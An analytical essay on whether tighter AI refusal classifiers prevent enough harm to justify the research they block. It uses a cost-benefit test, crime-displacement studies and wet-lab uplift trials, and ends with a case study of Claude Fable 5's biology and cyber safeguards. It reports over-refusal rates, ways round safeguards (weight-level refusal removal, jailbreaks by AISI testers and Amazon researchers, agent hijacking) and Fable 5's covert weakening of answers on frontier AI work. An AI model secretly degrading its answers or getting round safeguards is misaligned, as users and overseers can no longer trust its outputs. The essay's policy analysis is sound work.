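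The safeguards a developer trains into a model mostly fail against someone who can alter it. AISI writes that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. CAISI writes that people can get around the safeguards of any open-weight model they host themselves, however well it resists jailbreaks. Classifiers, monitoring and bans protect only the developer's own service, because someone who runs the model on other machines can leave them out.

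Removing dangerous material from the training data holds up better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models with about 7 billion parameters, trained on filtered data, withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on text about biological threats. They could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, though. Today's leading open-weight models are also far larger than the ones in the study.

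Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware, which may keep some novices from doing it, but they can rent access instead. At list prices, a long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A company that rents out access could add its own filters and keep records as another safeguard, but not every host is required to.

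### Honest users switch too

Researchers can rent the same models as attackers for the same price, so where a good substitute exists, a refusal hinders them less than you would expect from the refusal rates.

Switching is harder for an organization that has built its work around one provider. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, points out that a security team that wants to run its own model may wait months for the hardware, and that most teams don't employ people who could operate it. As a compromise, it suggests using software that detects refusals and automatically sends the refused prompts to a smaller model the team controls.

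Researchers who switch also lose protections unrelated to refusals, such as resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and an AI agent obeys them. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI developed attacks specifically for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. A hospital's security team that moves its agents to an open-weight model to avoid refusals may make those agents easier to hijack.

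When a virologist and an attacker both leave for an open-weight model, the provider also loses the chance to investigate the attacker's pattern of requests, and the virologist has less reason to apply for looser safeguards. If stricter refusals drive away researchers and attackers in the same proportion, they do little to change who gets help and mainly shift both groups to another model, usually one that refuses less.

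### What burglars do when a door is locked

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many refused attackers switch to another model. Cisco Talos writes that state-sponsored groups moved to models they host themselves after AI companies banned them, but gives no source.

Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades, and their work offers a useful analogy. They call it displacement when a measure such as better locks or street lighting leads offenders to commit crimes elsewhere, at another time or in another way. The critics' third premise is, in effect, that displacement is nearly total.

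Preventing crime in one place or form usually doesn't move all of it to another. *Displacement: A Review of the Empirical Literature* (Hesseling, 1994) found no sign of displacement in 22 of 55 studies. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of prevention projects, which contained 574 separate checks for displacement. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, and in 27%, crime also fell in places or forms that the project hadn't targeted. Where crime did move to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the project had achieved.

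The 26% is a share of checks, not offenders, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of burglars went elsewhere. It does show that the prediction "they'll just go somewhere else" has often failed, even though it sounded as obvious for burglary as it now does for AI.

Displacement is probably more common with AI models than with the crimes in these reviews. A burglar who moves to another neighborhood has to travel there and learn which houses are empty, while a refused user can paste the same text into another model. The intermediary that served the chikungunya researchers did this automatically, so its customers may not even have known that Claude had refused. Many of the crimes in these reviews were also opportunistic, while the premise is about determined attackers. Critics already expect impulsive attackers, who most resemble the opportunists, to give up.

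Counting displaced attackers also works differently from counting displaced burglaries. A city that prevents 100 burglaries and displaces 30 is 70 burglaries better off. If a biology classifier turns away 100 would-be attackers and 30 of them get the same help from another model, the result depends almost entirely on whether any of those 30 could have carried out an attack.

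## Weighing the harm prevented against the research lost

To judge whether tighter refusals lose much research and prevent little harm, someone has to estimate both amounts and compare them. This is true even if the critics are right that compliant researchers mostly give up, while the determined attackers behind most of the harm get equivalent help anyway. If one of the few attackers who fail to find a substitute would have started an epidemic, stopping that person could justify losing a great deal of research.

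### A test for one step of tightening

A provider considering a stricter threshold needs to estimate:

- *A*, the number of attacks for which it would newly refuse help
- *b*, the bypass rate among those attackers
- *h*, the expected harm that the help would add to each attack
- *B*, the number of legitimate requests it would newly refuse
- *g*, the share of those requests that researchers abandon
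- *v*, the value lost when they abandon one
- *f*, the cost of recovering one they don't abandon, for instance by rephrasing it or asking another model

Tightening pays if

Σ *A*(1 − *b*)*h* > *B*[*gv* + (1 − *g*)*f*]

where Σ means adding up the results for each type of attacker. The left side is the harm prevented and the right side is the research lost.

*h* is the expected damage that a model's help adds, not the damage a successful attack would do. If an attacker has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion epidemic without the help and a 2-in-100,000 chance with it, *h* is $10 million. If the attacker would succeed anyway, or would fail even with help, *h* is zero.

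The test does not count the delay a refusal causes, so it treats an attacker who finds a substitute after six months the same as one who finds it in a minute. It also does not count the benefit of drawing an investigator's attention to a suspicious account.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A provider tightens its biology filter, which then refuses an additional million legitimate requests over a year. Researchers abandon 30% of them, at a loss of $50 each, and recover the rest at a cost of $5 each. The total cost is $18.5 million, of which $15 million comes from the abandoned requests.

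Five dollars pays for about five minutes of a researcher's time at $60 an hour. That isn't far from the time involved in the one well-documented case, the saponin question on bede.im, which other models answered in 3 to 27 minutes. The 30% is more of a guess, since the only large study of what users do after a refusal covers anonymous chatbot users rather than scientists.

The tighter filter also refuses 100 attackers. If *h* is $1 million, tightening is worthwhile only if the bypass rate is below 81.5%, so the filter has to stop at least 19 of them. If *h* is $10 million, tightening is worthwhile up to a bypass rate of about 98%, so stopping two attackers is enough.

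A high bypass rate reduces the step's benefit, but whether that benefit exceeds the cost also depends on *h*. If 90% of attackers get through and *h* is $1 million, the step prevents $10 million in harm, which is less than it costs. If *h* is $10 million, it prevents $100 million, five times its cost.

The $50 value used so far for an abandoned request may be about right for a student's question, but some of the refused researchers are working on protection against the same dangers. Suppose that 600 of the 300,000 abandoned requests, or one in 500, would each have averted $250,000 in harm, perhaps by getting a diagnostic test into use sooner. The cost then rises by $150 million to $168.5 million. At a bypass rate of 90% and an *h* of $10 million, the step now produces a net loss of $68.5 million.

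| Expected harm per attack (*h*) | Highest bypass rate at which tightening pays | The same, with the lost protective work |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 81.5% | None |
| $10 million | 98.2% | 83.2% |
| $100 million | 99.8% | 98.3% |

According to Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, many scientists argue that biological AI helps biodefense more than it helps attackers, because researchers can use the same tools to create antitoxins, diagnostic methods and treatments. Others warn that poorly designed safeguards could hold back researchers, especially in under-resourced settings.

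This argument is about the tools as a whole, and it could be true even if almost none of the newly refused requests came from such work. A provider could find out how many did by having biologists read a random sample of the requests that only the stricter setting would refuse. That share matters a great deal in the example, where one request in 500 accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the cost.

### Why average bypass rates mislead

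The test calculates the harm prevented for each type of attacker separately, then adds the results, because the most dangerous attackers are probably also the best at getting around refusals. Suppose the 100 attackers are 90 novices and ten specialists. Each novice has a 50% chance of finding equivalent help, and *h* is $200,000. Each specialist has a 98% chance, and *h* is $50 million. The step prevents $9 million in harm from the novices and $10 million from the specialists. The total, $19 million, is barely more than the original cost of $18.5 million.

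Averaging the two groups first gives a bypass rate of 54.8% and an expected harm of $5.18 million. Calculating the harm prevented from these averages gives $234 million, about 12 times the correct figure.

An average over everyone the system refuses is also a poor guide to the effect of refusing more people. Suppose a system refuses 900 attackers, and 630 of them (70%) get equivalent help anyway. After the provider tightens the threshold, the system refuses 1,000, and 728 (72.8%) get equivalent help. The average has barely changed, but 98 of the 100 newly refused attackers got help. The provider has stopped two more people, compared with the 30 expected from the old average.

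Looking only at the people whose first request is newly refused can also understate the harm that a stricter threshold prevents. If the threshold catches some of the harmless-looking questions into which attackers split their tasks, the bypass rate could fall among the original 900 as well. A fall of one percentage point would stop nine more attackers, more than the two in the newly refused group. A provider should therefore compare the total harm at the two settings.

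The newly refused requests are also usually less dangerous than those the filter already caught, so *h* tends to fall with each step. The exceptions are disguised requests, which can score low and still be dangerous.

A stricter system may prevent no additional harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several defenses against jailbreaks, including an added prompt that primes the model to refuse. The prompt blocked nothing harmful, but with it the model left 39 of 100 benign requests unanswered, compared with 8 without any defenses.

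More often, harmful answers and refusals of benign prompts both change. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) finds that attaching an irrelevant image makes models that accept pictures refuse more. In three models, refusals of borderline but benign prompts rose by 51, 34 and 23 percentage points, while harmful answers fell by 18, 5 and 6 points. The five-point drop could be chance.

The paper then calculates how much worse a harmful answer would have to be than a wrongful refusal to justify this. Given 100,000 prompts, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, the first model would refuse about 51,000 more benign prompts and give 18 fewer harmful answers. Each harmful answer would therefore have to be about 2,800 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If nine in ten of the people refused a harmful answer got it elsewhere, the figure would be about 28,000.

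A provider might accept a ratio of 28,000 for biology. In the invented example, an attack with an *h* of $1 million is 54,000 times as costly as the average wrongful refusal. But the prompts in this study were mostly about subjects such as privacy, self-harm and violence, where that ratio is much harder to defend. The benign prompts were also chosen for being borderline, so the cost of wrongful refusals would be lower on ordinary traffic.

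### What novices can do in a laboratory

For biology, *h* depends heavily on whether a model's advice lets people do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory, without instructions or teachers. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet.

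The tasks modeled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the participants with models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) completed all three.

The models ran without safety classifiers, so provider-side filters can't explain the result. People like these, using mid-2025 models, would have finished very little work for a filter to prevent.

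The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, though. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting about 19% of participants to succeed without models and 40% with them. So few succeeded that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

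Participants with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An attacker wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks, so partial progress could matter more outside the trial. But an attacker would have to find a laboratory and obtain the materials, both of which the trial supplied.

How much a better chatbot would help depends on what held the novices back. It may not help much if they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by doing laboratory work, but it would remove the obstacle if the problem was bad advice. A reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem.

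Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined how participants with models did on the DNA assembly task. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 of the 60 who requested any materials used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Most had seemed to fail in the lab work itself, because the original coding suggested that 56 people had requested the right materials and only 12 made the correct product. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them right.

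That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on step, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% instead of 21%. If better advice had brought all 60 to that point and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis of this step also covers only the participants with models, so it can't show how much more they would have gained than people using the internet.

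Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. So the trial is good evidence that *h* was low for novices in 2025, but much weaker evidence about the models providers are restricting now. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

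### From laboratory skill to expected harm

Even a perfect trial would give only one part of *h*. Someone would still have to estimate how many people want to cause an epidemic, how many would be caught, and how many deaths would follow. Researchers rely mainly on forecasts for these estimates.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting before and after they learned the trial's result. Beforehand, the median forecaster expected 27% of participants with models to succeed. Among the 65 who answered both surveys, the median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters gave a median of 0.7% when told to imagine a later trial in which models made novices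 five times as likely to succeed.

We can check the invented example against these numbers. One hundred attackers with a 1-in-100,000 chance each add up to a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster in a year. That is between a third and a half of the total risk the median forecaster estimated from all human causes, including laboratory accidents. Tightening a filter by one step is unlikely to affect that much of the risk. An *h* of $10 million may be plausible for a few specialists, but it is probably far too high as an average for everyone the filter newly refuses.

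If models do turn out to help, and an outbreak costs $1 trillion, raising the annual risk from 0.3% to 0.7% would add roughly $4 billion a year in expected harm. Tightening that removed 1% of the added risk would prevent about $40 million of that harm, more than the $18.5 million cost in the example but much less than the $168.5 million.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates expected deaths by multiplying the number of people with relevant training by the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try, the chance that the release becomes an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, the yearly risk of an epidemic from a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. That corresponds to 12,000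 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

The 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13%, wide enough that it could change whether the benefits exceed the costs. The estimate is also conditional on a gain in skill that the 2025 trial did not find. The reviewers' median was lower, at 0.6%. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put the annual risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain abilities.

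Righetti's model also shows why counting refused attackers can be misleading. In the model, each attack has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the rise in risk amounts to roughly one additional attack every 20 years. Nearly all the harm would come from that rare attacker, and a provider that refuses 100 suspicious users a year would usually not have encountered that person.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports the same experts' estimates of the effect of mitigations. But a forecast for a whole package of safeguards gives their average effect, so a provider can't use it to decide whether to lower the threshold of a filter it already has.

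Cyberattacks are common enough that researchers can roughly estimate their cost. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, they calculate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. They stress that most of the inputs are their own judgments. When they applied the same method to biology, they found too little evidence to give any figure.

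About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malicious software. If that is right, the fourth premise fails for cybersecurity, because this harm comes from large numbers of less skilled criminals. However, Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed this distribution.

They also set the benefit to defenders at zero, so they estimate only the left side of the test. When they assume that defenders' use of AI cancels three-quarters of the harm from the less skilled attacks, the total falls to $30.7 billion. Neither figure shows what stricter refusals would be worth, since that depends on how much of the harm comes from requests near the threshold and how many of the attackers making those requests could use another model.

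### Five questions about a cybersecurity request

A system can't estimate global cybercrime losses every time someone asks for help with a server. Linder and colleagues offer a more practical rule, based on five properties of the request:

- **Offensive action contribution:** how much of an attack the answer would carry out, from almost none to nearly all of it.
- **Offensive risk:** how much harm that attack could do, taking into account how far it could spread, how easily victims could recover and how likely they are to notice it.
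- **Technical complexity:** how much expertise the answer contains. A simple answer adds little to what an attacker could find with a search engine.
- **Defensive benefit:** how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users:** how often honest people ask for this.

Linder and colleagues judge the danger of each answer individually but add up the benefit over all users, because they think a few attackers pose most of the risk.

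The properties can separate requests that other classifications treat as identical. For example, the standard catalogs use the same attack technique to cover making a script run whenever someone logs in to a Windows computer and making software load whenever a certain network device starts. The Windows request is common, needs little expertise and carries low risk. The network device request is rarer, needs an expert, and concerns equipment on which an intrusion is harder to detect.

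A developer combines the ratings in a decision tree. The strictest of the three example policies uses only two properties, and answers a request if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The other two policies use all five. The example requests show how the choice of policy affects defenders:

| Request | Contribution to an attack | Risk | Benefit | Strict policy | Middle policy | Permissive policy |
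|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review a domain's settings and suggest security improvements | Almost none | Medium | Significant | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| Turn off alerts for traffic to certain addresses outside business hours | Minimal | Medium | Moderate | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |

Under the strict policy, the AI refuses based on risk alone, so it won't review the settings even though its answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack. Linder and colleagues say this policy is certain to be overly restrictive, and they recommend none of the three policies.

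The properties correspond fairly closely to the terms of the test. Contribution, risk and complexity together approximate *h*, defensive benefit resembles *v*, and frequency indicates how large *B* would be. The framework also lets a developer tighten one kind of request at a time and check how much research is lost before going further, which is difficult with a single score for all requests.

But the framework has no property that corresponds to *A*, the number of attackers who ask. Linder and colleagues suggest adding one for how often people make a request with bad intentions. The framework also omits the availability of other models, so following it could mean refusing to write a complex exploit that an open-weight model would write for a dollar. And experts have to assign the ratings, but they don't always agree.

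The frequency property could also lead a developer to undervalue protective work. Refusing a rare request inconveniences few people, so under the framework, rarity favors refusal. In the invented example, however, almost all of the loss came from one abandoned request in 500. A security team responding to a new kind of attack will ask questions that hardly anyone has asked before, and those may be the most valuable to answer. The defensive benefit rating could correct for this, but only if the person assigning it recognizes what the request is for.

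### Acting before the evidence is in

The precautionary argument for acting on such uncertain estimates of *h* is that waiting for better ones may be more dangerous than acting too early, because an epidemic can't be undone, whereas a provider can relax an overly strict threshold within a day.

Developers already classify models cautiously when the evidence is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI applied its "High" biological risk category to GPT-5 in 2025 without definitive evidence that the model belonged there, and that Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed a similar threshold.

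One of the wet-lab trial's authors, in a post for the evaluation organization METR (2026), recommends building safeguards early, before a trial has proved the danger. Companies launched four new frontier models while the wet-lab trial was running, and safeguards take months to build. If a company waited for proof, people would be using the dangerous model in the meantime. The author adds that stress-testing and customers' complaints can help a developer reduce false positives before the safeguards become essential.

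This is a good argument for having a classifier ready, but a weaker one for making it strict. A company can build a classifier, test it on real traffic and let it block only the clearest cases until the evidence changes. The METR post itself says that a few months at a somewhat higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the safeguards later. That reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.

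The losses from caution aren't always reversible either. A company can relax a filter the day after an outbreak ends, but the researchers it refused during the outbreak will still have lost those weeks of work. A provider also hears far more about the research lost than about the harm prevented, because researchers complain about refusals and attackers who gave up don't report it. A company with a strict setting can therefore learn a good deal about *B* and *v* but almost nothing about *A* and *h*.

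### When a tiny probability can justify anything

The critics' best reply to the precautionary argument is that it has no obvious stopping point, because the larger the feared disaster, the smaller the risk needed to justify a precaution. In the original example, at a bypass rate of 98%, the provider stops two attackers at a cost of $18.5 million, so *h* has to exceed $9.25 million for the step to be worthwhile. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the step is worthwhile if the model's help raises the chance of it by more than about 1 in 108,000. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, an increase of about 1 in 11 million is enough.

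Laboratory studies of novices cannot distinguish a chance of 1 in 11 million from one of 1 in a billion. Anyone who wants a stricter filter can therefore make the calculation favor it by imagining a larger disaster. The same reasoning would justify refusing every question about microbes, and then removing microbiology textbooks from libraries. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism: a minute chance of an enormous outcome outweighs everything else in a decision.

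The same reasoning can count against the filter. If each of the 300,000 abandoned requests had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to something that would prevent a $1 trillion epidemic, the expected loss would be $1,000 per request and $300 million in total. That exceeds the filter's $100 million benefit at a bypass rate of 90%. There is no way to check this probability or the one assumed for attackers. Someone who counts speculative disasters from attacks but only wasted minutes from refusals has biased the comparison toward the filter from the start.

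Ignoring small probabilities altogether would also be a mistake. A 0.2% yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people is small, but governments and insurers routinely spend money on risks of that size. It differs from the 1-in-11-million chance because forecasters can use evidence to debate the estimate and can revise it when a trial surprises them, as 35 of the 65 did.

The risk reductions a provider claims for successive restrictions also can't add up to more than the total risk. If it claims that one step of tightening removes a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster, it can make the same claim for at most two or three steps before the sum exceeds the median forecaster's estimate of the risk. To defend a fourth step, it would have to explain why the forecasters are wrong or admit that it set *h* too high in the earlier steps. This limit prevents a provider from using the same estimate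 to justify an unlimited series of restrictions, though it doesn't settle how strict a filter should be.

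## Claude Fable 5: a threshold tightened, then relaxed

Anthropic had to choose a real threshold under this kind of uncertainty when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and it then changed that threshold several times in five months. It announced each change with a date and usually a percentage, which makes Fable 5 the best-documented case of a provider tightening its safeguards and then relaxing them. The announcements include a fair amount of information about how many requests each setting blocked, but much less about what the blocks achieved.

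### Most of biology, sent to a weaker model

On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners, and as Fable 5, to everyone. Fable 5 had classifiers that passed flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and most requests about biology and chemistry, including plainly harmless ones.

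Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic no longer trusted that approach, partly because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and partly because its models had become better at practical scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. It beat specialized protein models, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained it for the task.

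Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, an account of their safety tests, contains evidence on both sides. In one exercise, six PhD biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outscored all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But every team used the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. When five other teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but it was much less sure of this than with earlier models.

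Anthropic later explained that it had accepted many false positives because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". It said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. In that case, a virologist would have spent June using Opus 4.8, the same model that answered after a fallback. The broad block therefore left biologists little worse off than a delay would have, and it gave everyone else the new model. But biologists were much worse off than they would have been if Anthropic had released the model with a narrower filter, which it could also have done.

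Users of Anthropic's own apps got the fallback automatically. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 had to set one up, and until they did, flagged requests failed.

### What the bug bounty tested

Anthropic announced at launch that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards for cash rewards, without finding a universal jailbreak. According to the system card, testers in the public competition attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, while a private competition covered Fable 5 itself. The public testers made about 100,000 attempts, and the 1,000 hours is Anthropic's estimate of the time they spent, which works out to about 36 seconds per attempt. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks.

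Experts at the UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, they could get the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, though they couldn't reliably get a complete one. They were still testing when Fable 5 launched, and the institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but didn't expect them to be unbreakable.

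A hundred thousand short attempts are weak evidence about a criminal group willing to spend a week on a single attempt. The institute's results are better evidence, and they suggest that such a group could have gotten at least some help. All of these tests used cybersecurity tasks, so they don't show how hard it was to get past the much broader biology classifier.

The safeguards were very reliable against people who made no effort to hide what they were doing, flagging 407 of 410 attempts at a benchmark for writing exploits. But the flag came after 27 turns on average, so an honest security tester could lose a lot of work before learning that the model wouldn't finish it.

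### Complaints from researchers

Security researchers soon objected. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO (in an article reposted on longform.social) that in his first tests Fable 5 handed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8.

The French article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* reports researchers' complaints that keyword filters were blocking tasks as simple as code analysis. They were probably wrong about the keywords, because the system card describes a two-stage classifier modeled on Anthropic's earlier ones. But a classifier that reacts to whether a request broadly resembles an attack can easily look like a keyword filter to the person it blocks.

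*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) reports that the classifiers also blocked the tasks in ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

In biology, users reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, writes that the over-blocking became a running joke. These complaints can't be turned into a rate of over-blocking, since nobody knows how many similar requests went through.

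### A limit that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also deliberately gave weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic added this restriction to avoid helping other developers build powerful models without adequate safeguards, not to stop weapons. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

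This resembled the proposal by Zhang and colleagues to mislead attackers instead of refusing them, and had the same drawback for honest users. AI researchers who got a poor answer could no longer tell whether the problem was hard or the answer had been deliberately weakened. Only three requests in 10,000 may have been affected, but any AI researcher had reason to doubt the other answers too.

Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

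Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologized. Since June 11, the system card has described a visible fallback to an Opus model instead. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it didn't fully address the broken trust. A count of refusals would miss that loss of trust, because a researcher who double-checks every answer or quietly moves to another model hasn't been refused anything.

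### Nineteen days without the model

On June 12, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, officials had learned that Amazon researchers had gotten past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

The order required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The company couldn't reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

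Anthropic then checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done after the bypass. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, at least eight in all, could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model. An attacker whom Fable 5 refused could therefore have gotten the same help from other models.

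Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities. An attacker could have gotten the same result there unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervened.

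Judged only by the harm it prevented, the classifier was not worth adding, because it increased over-refusals and gave almost no protection. The better argument for it is that Anthropic developed it with the government while the model was offline, and programmers were better off with an overcautious Fable 5 than with none. If the classifier helped end the suspension, that was a benefit, but it came from satisfying the government rather than from stopping attackers.

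This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the bypass look minor. But Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

### How wide the safety margin was

Anthropic had made Fable 5's safety margin much larger than that of any earlier model. In July, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity work it did and didn't mean to block:

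| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
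| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

Lee's incident response was benign by this standard. So was the log analysis that Hugging Face's staff attempted in July, much of which Anthropic's models, including Fable, refused to do. Anthropic would presumably count the refusals in both cases as mistakes.

By Anthropic's standard, refusing a penetration tester wouldn't be a mistake, even if the tester had the system owner's permission. This makes the company's later figures harder to interpret, because a classifier can make fewer mistakes by that standard while refusing just as many penetration testers as before.

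### Who gained in August

On August 7, Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, asked internal and external experts to review them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

The relaxed threshold helped patients asking about symptoms or lab results, as well as students and clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

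The 85% overall reduction could therefore include no reduction for researchers. Suppose that patients, students and clinicians accounted for 900 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks at launch, and professional researchers for the other 100. If the new classifier removed 850 fallbacks, all from the first group, researchers would still have 100, and their share of the total would rise from a tenth to two-thirds.

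The size of the cut also suggests that most people blocked at launch were asking everyday questions unrelated to anything an attacker would need. A very broad filter catches many more patients and students than scientists, although critics usually talk about the scientists. Each patient or student may lose little when a slightly weaker model explains a blood test, but a virologist who needs the stronger model for a difficult problem may lose much more.

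The August change involved a new classifier as well as a different threshold. Anthropic describes the new classifier as better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, so some of the reduction came from greater accuracy. The company checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement doesn't give a catch rate for either the old classifier or the new one. Without both rates, readers can't tell whether the 85% reduction weakened protection.

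### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) mentions 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, but this figure probably refers to the August reduction. Fable 5.1 had the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new version.

The new reduction was in cybersecurity. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports 60% fewer false positives, while Axios reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. These measures differ because some interventions are justified. Fable 5.1 also lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, whereas Anthropic had tried to stop Fable 5 from finding those that other models would miss. Allowing work that the classifier was previously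 designed to block reduces interventions but not false positives.

In the system card, Anthropic says it gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, yet it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The classifier may have become more accurate. But Anthropic defines a false positive here as a use that the classifier isn't intended to block, so it may not count some of the harmless requests that the classifier blocks deliberately as part of the margin.

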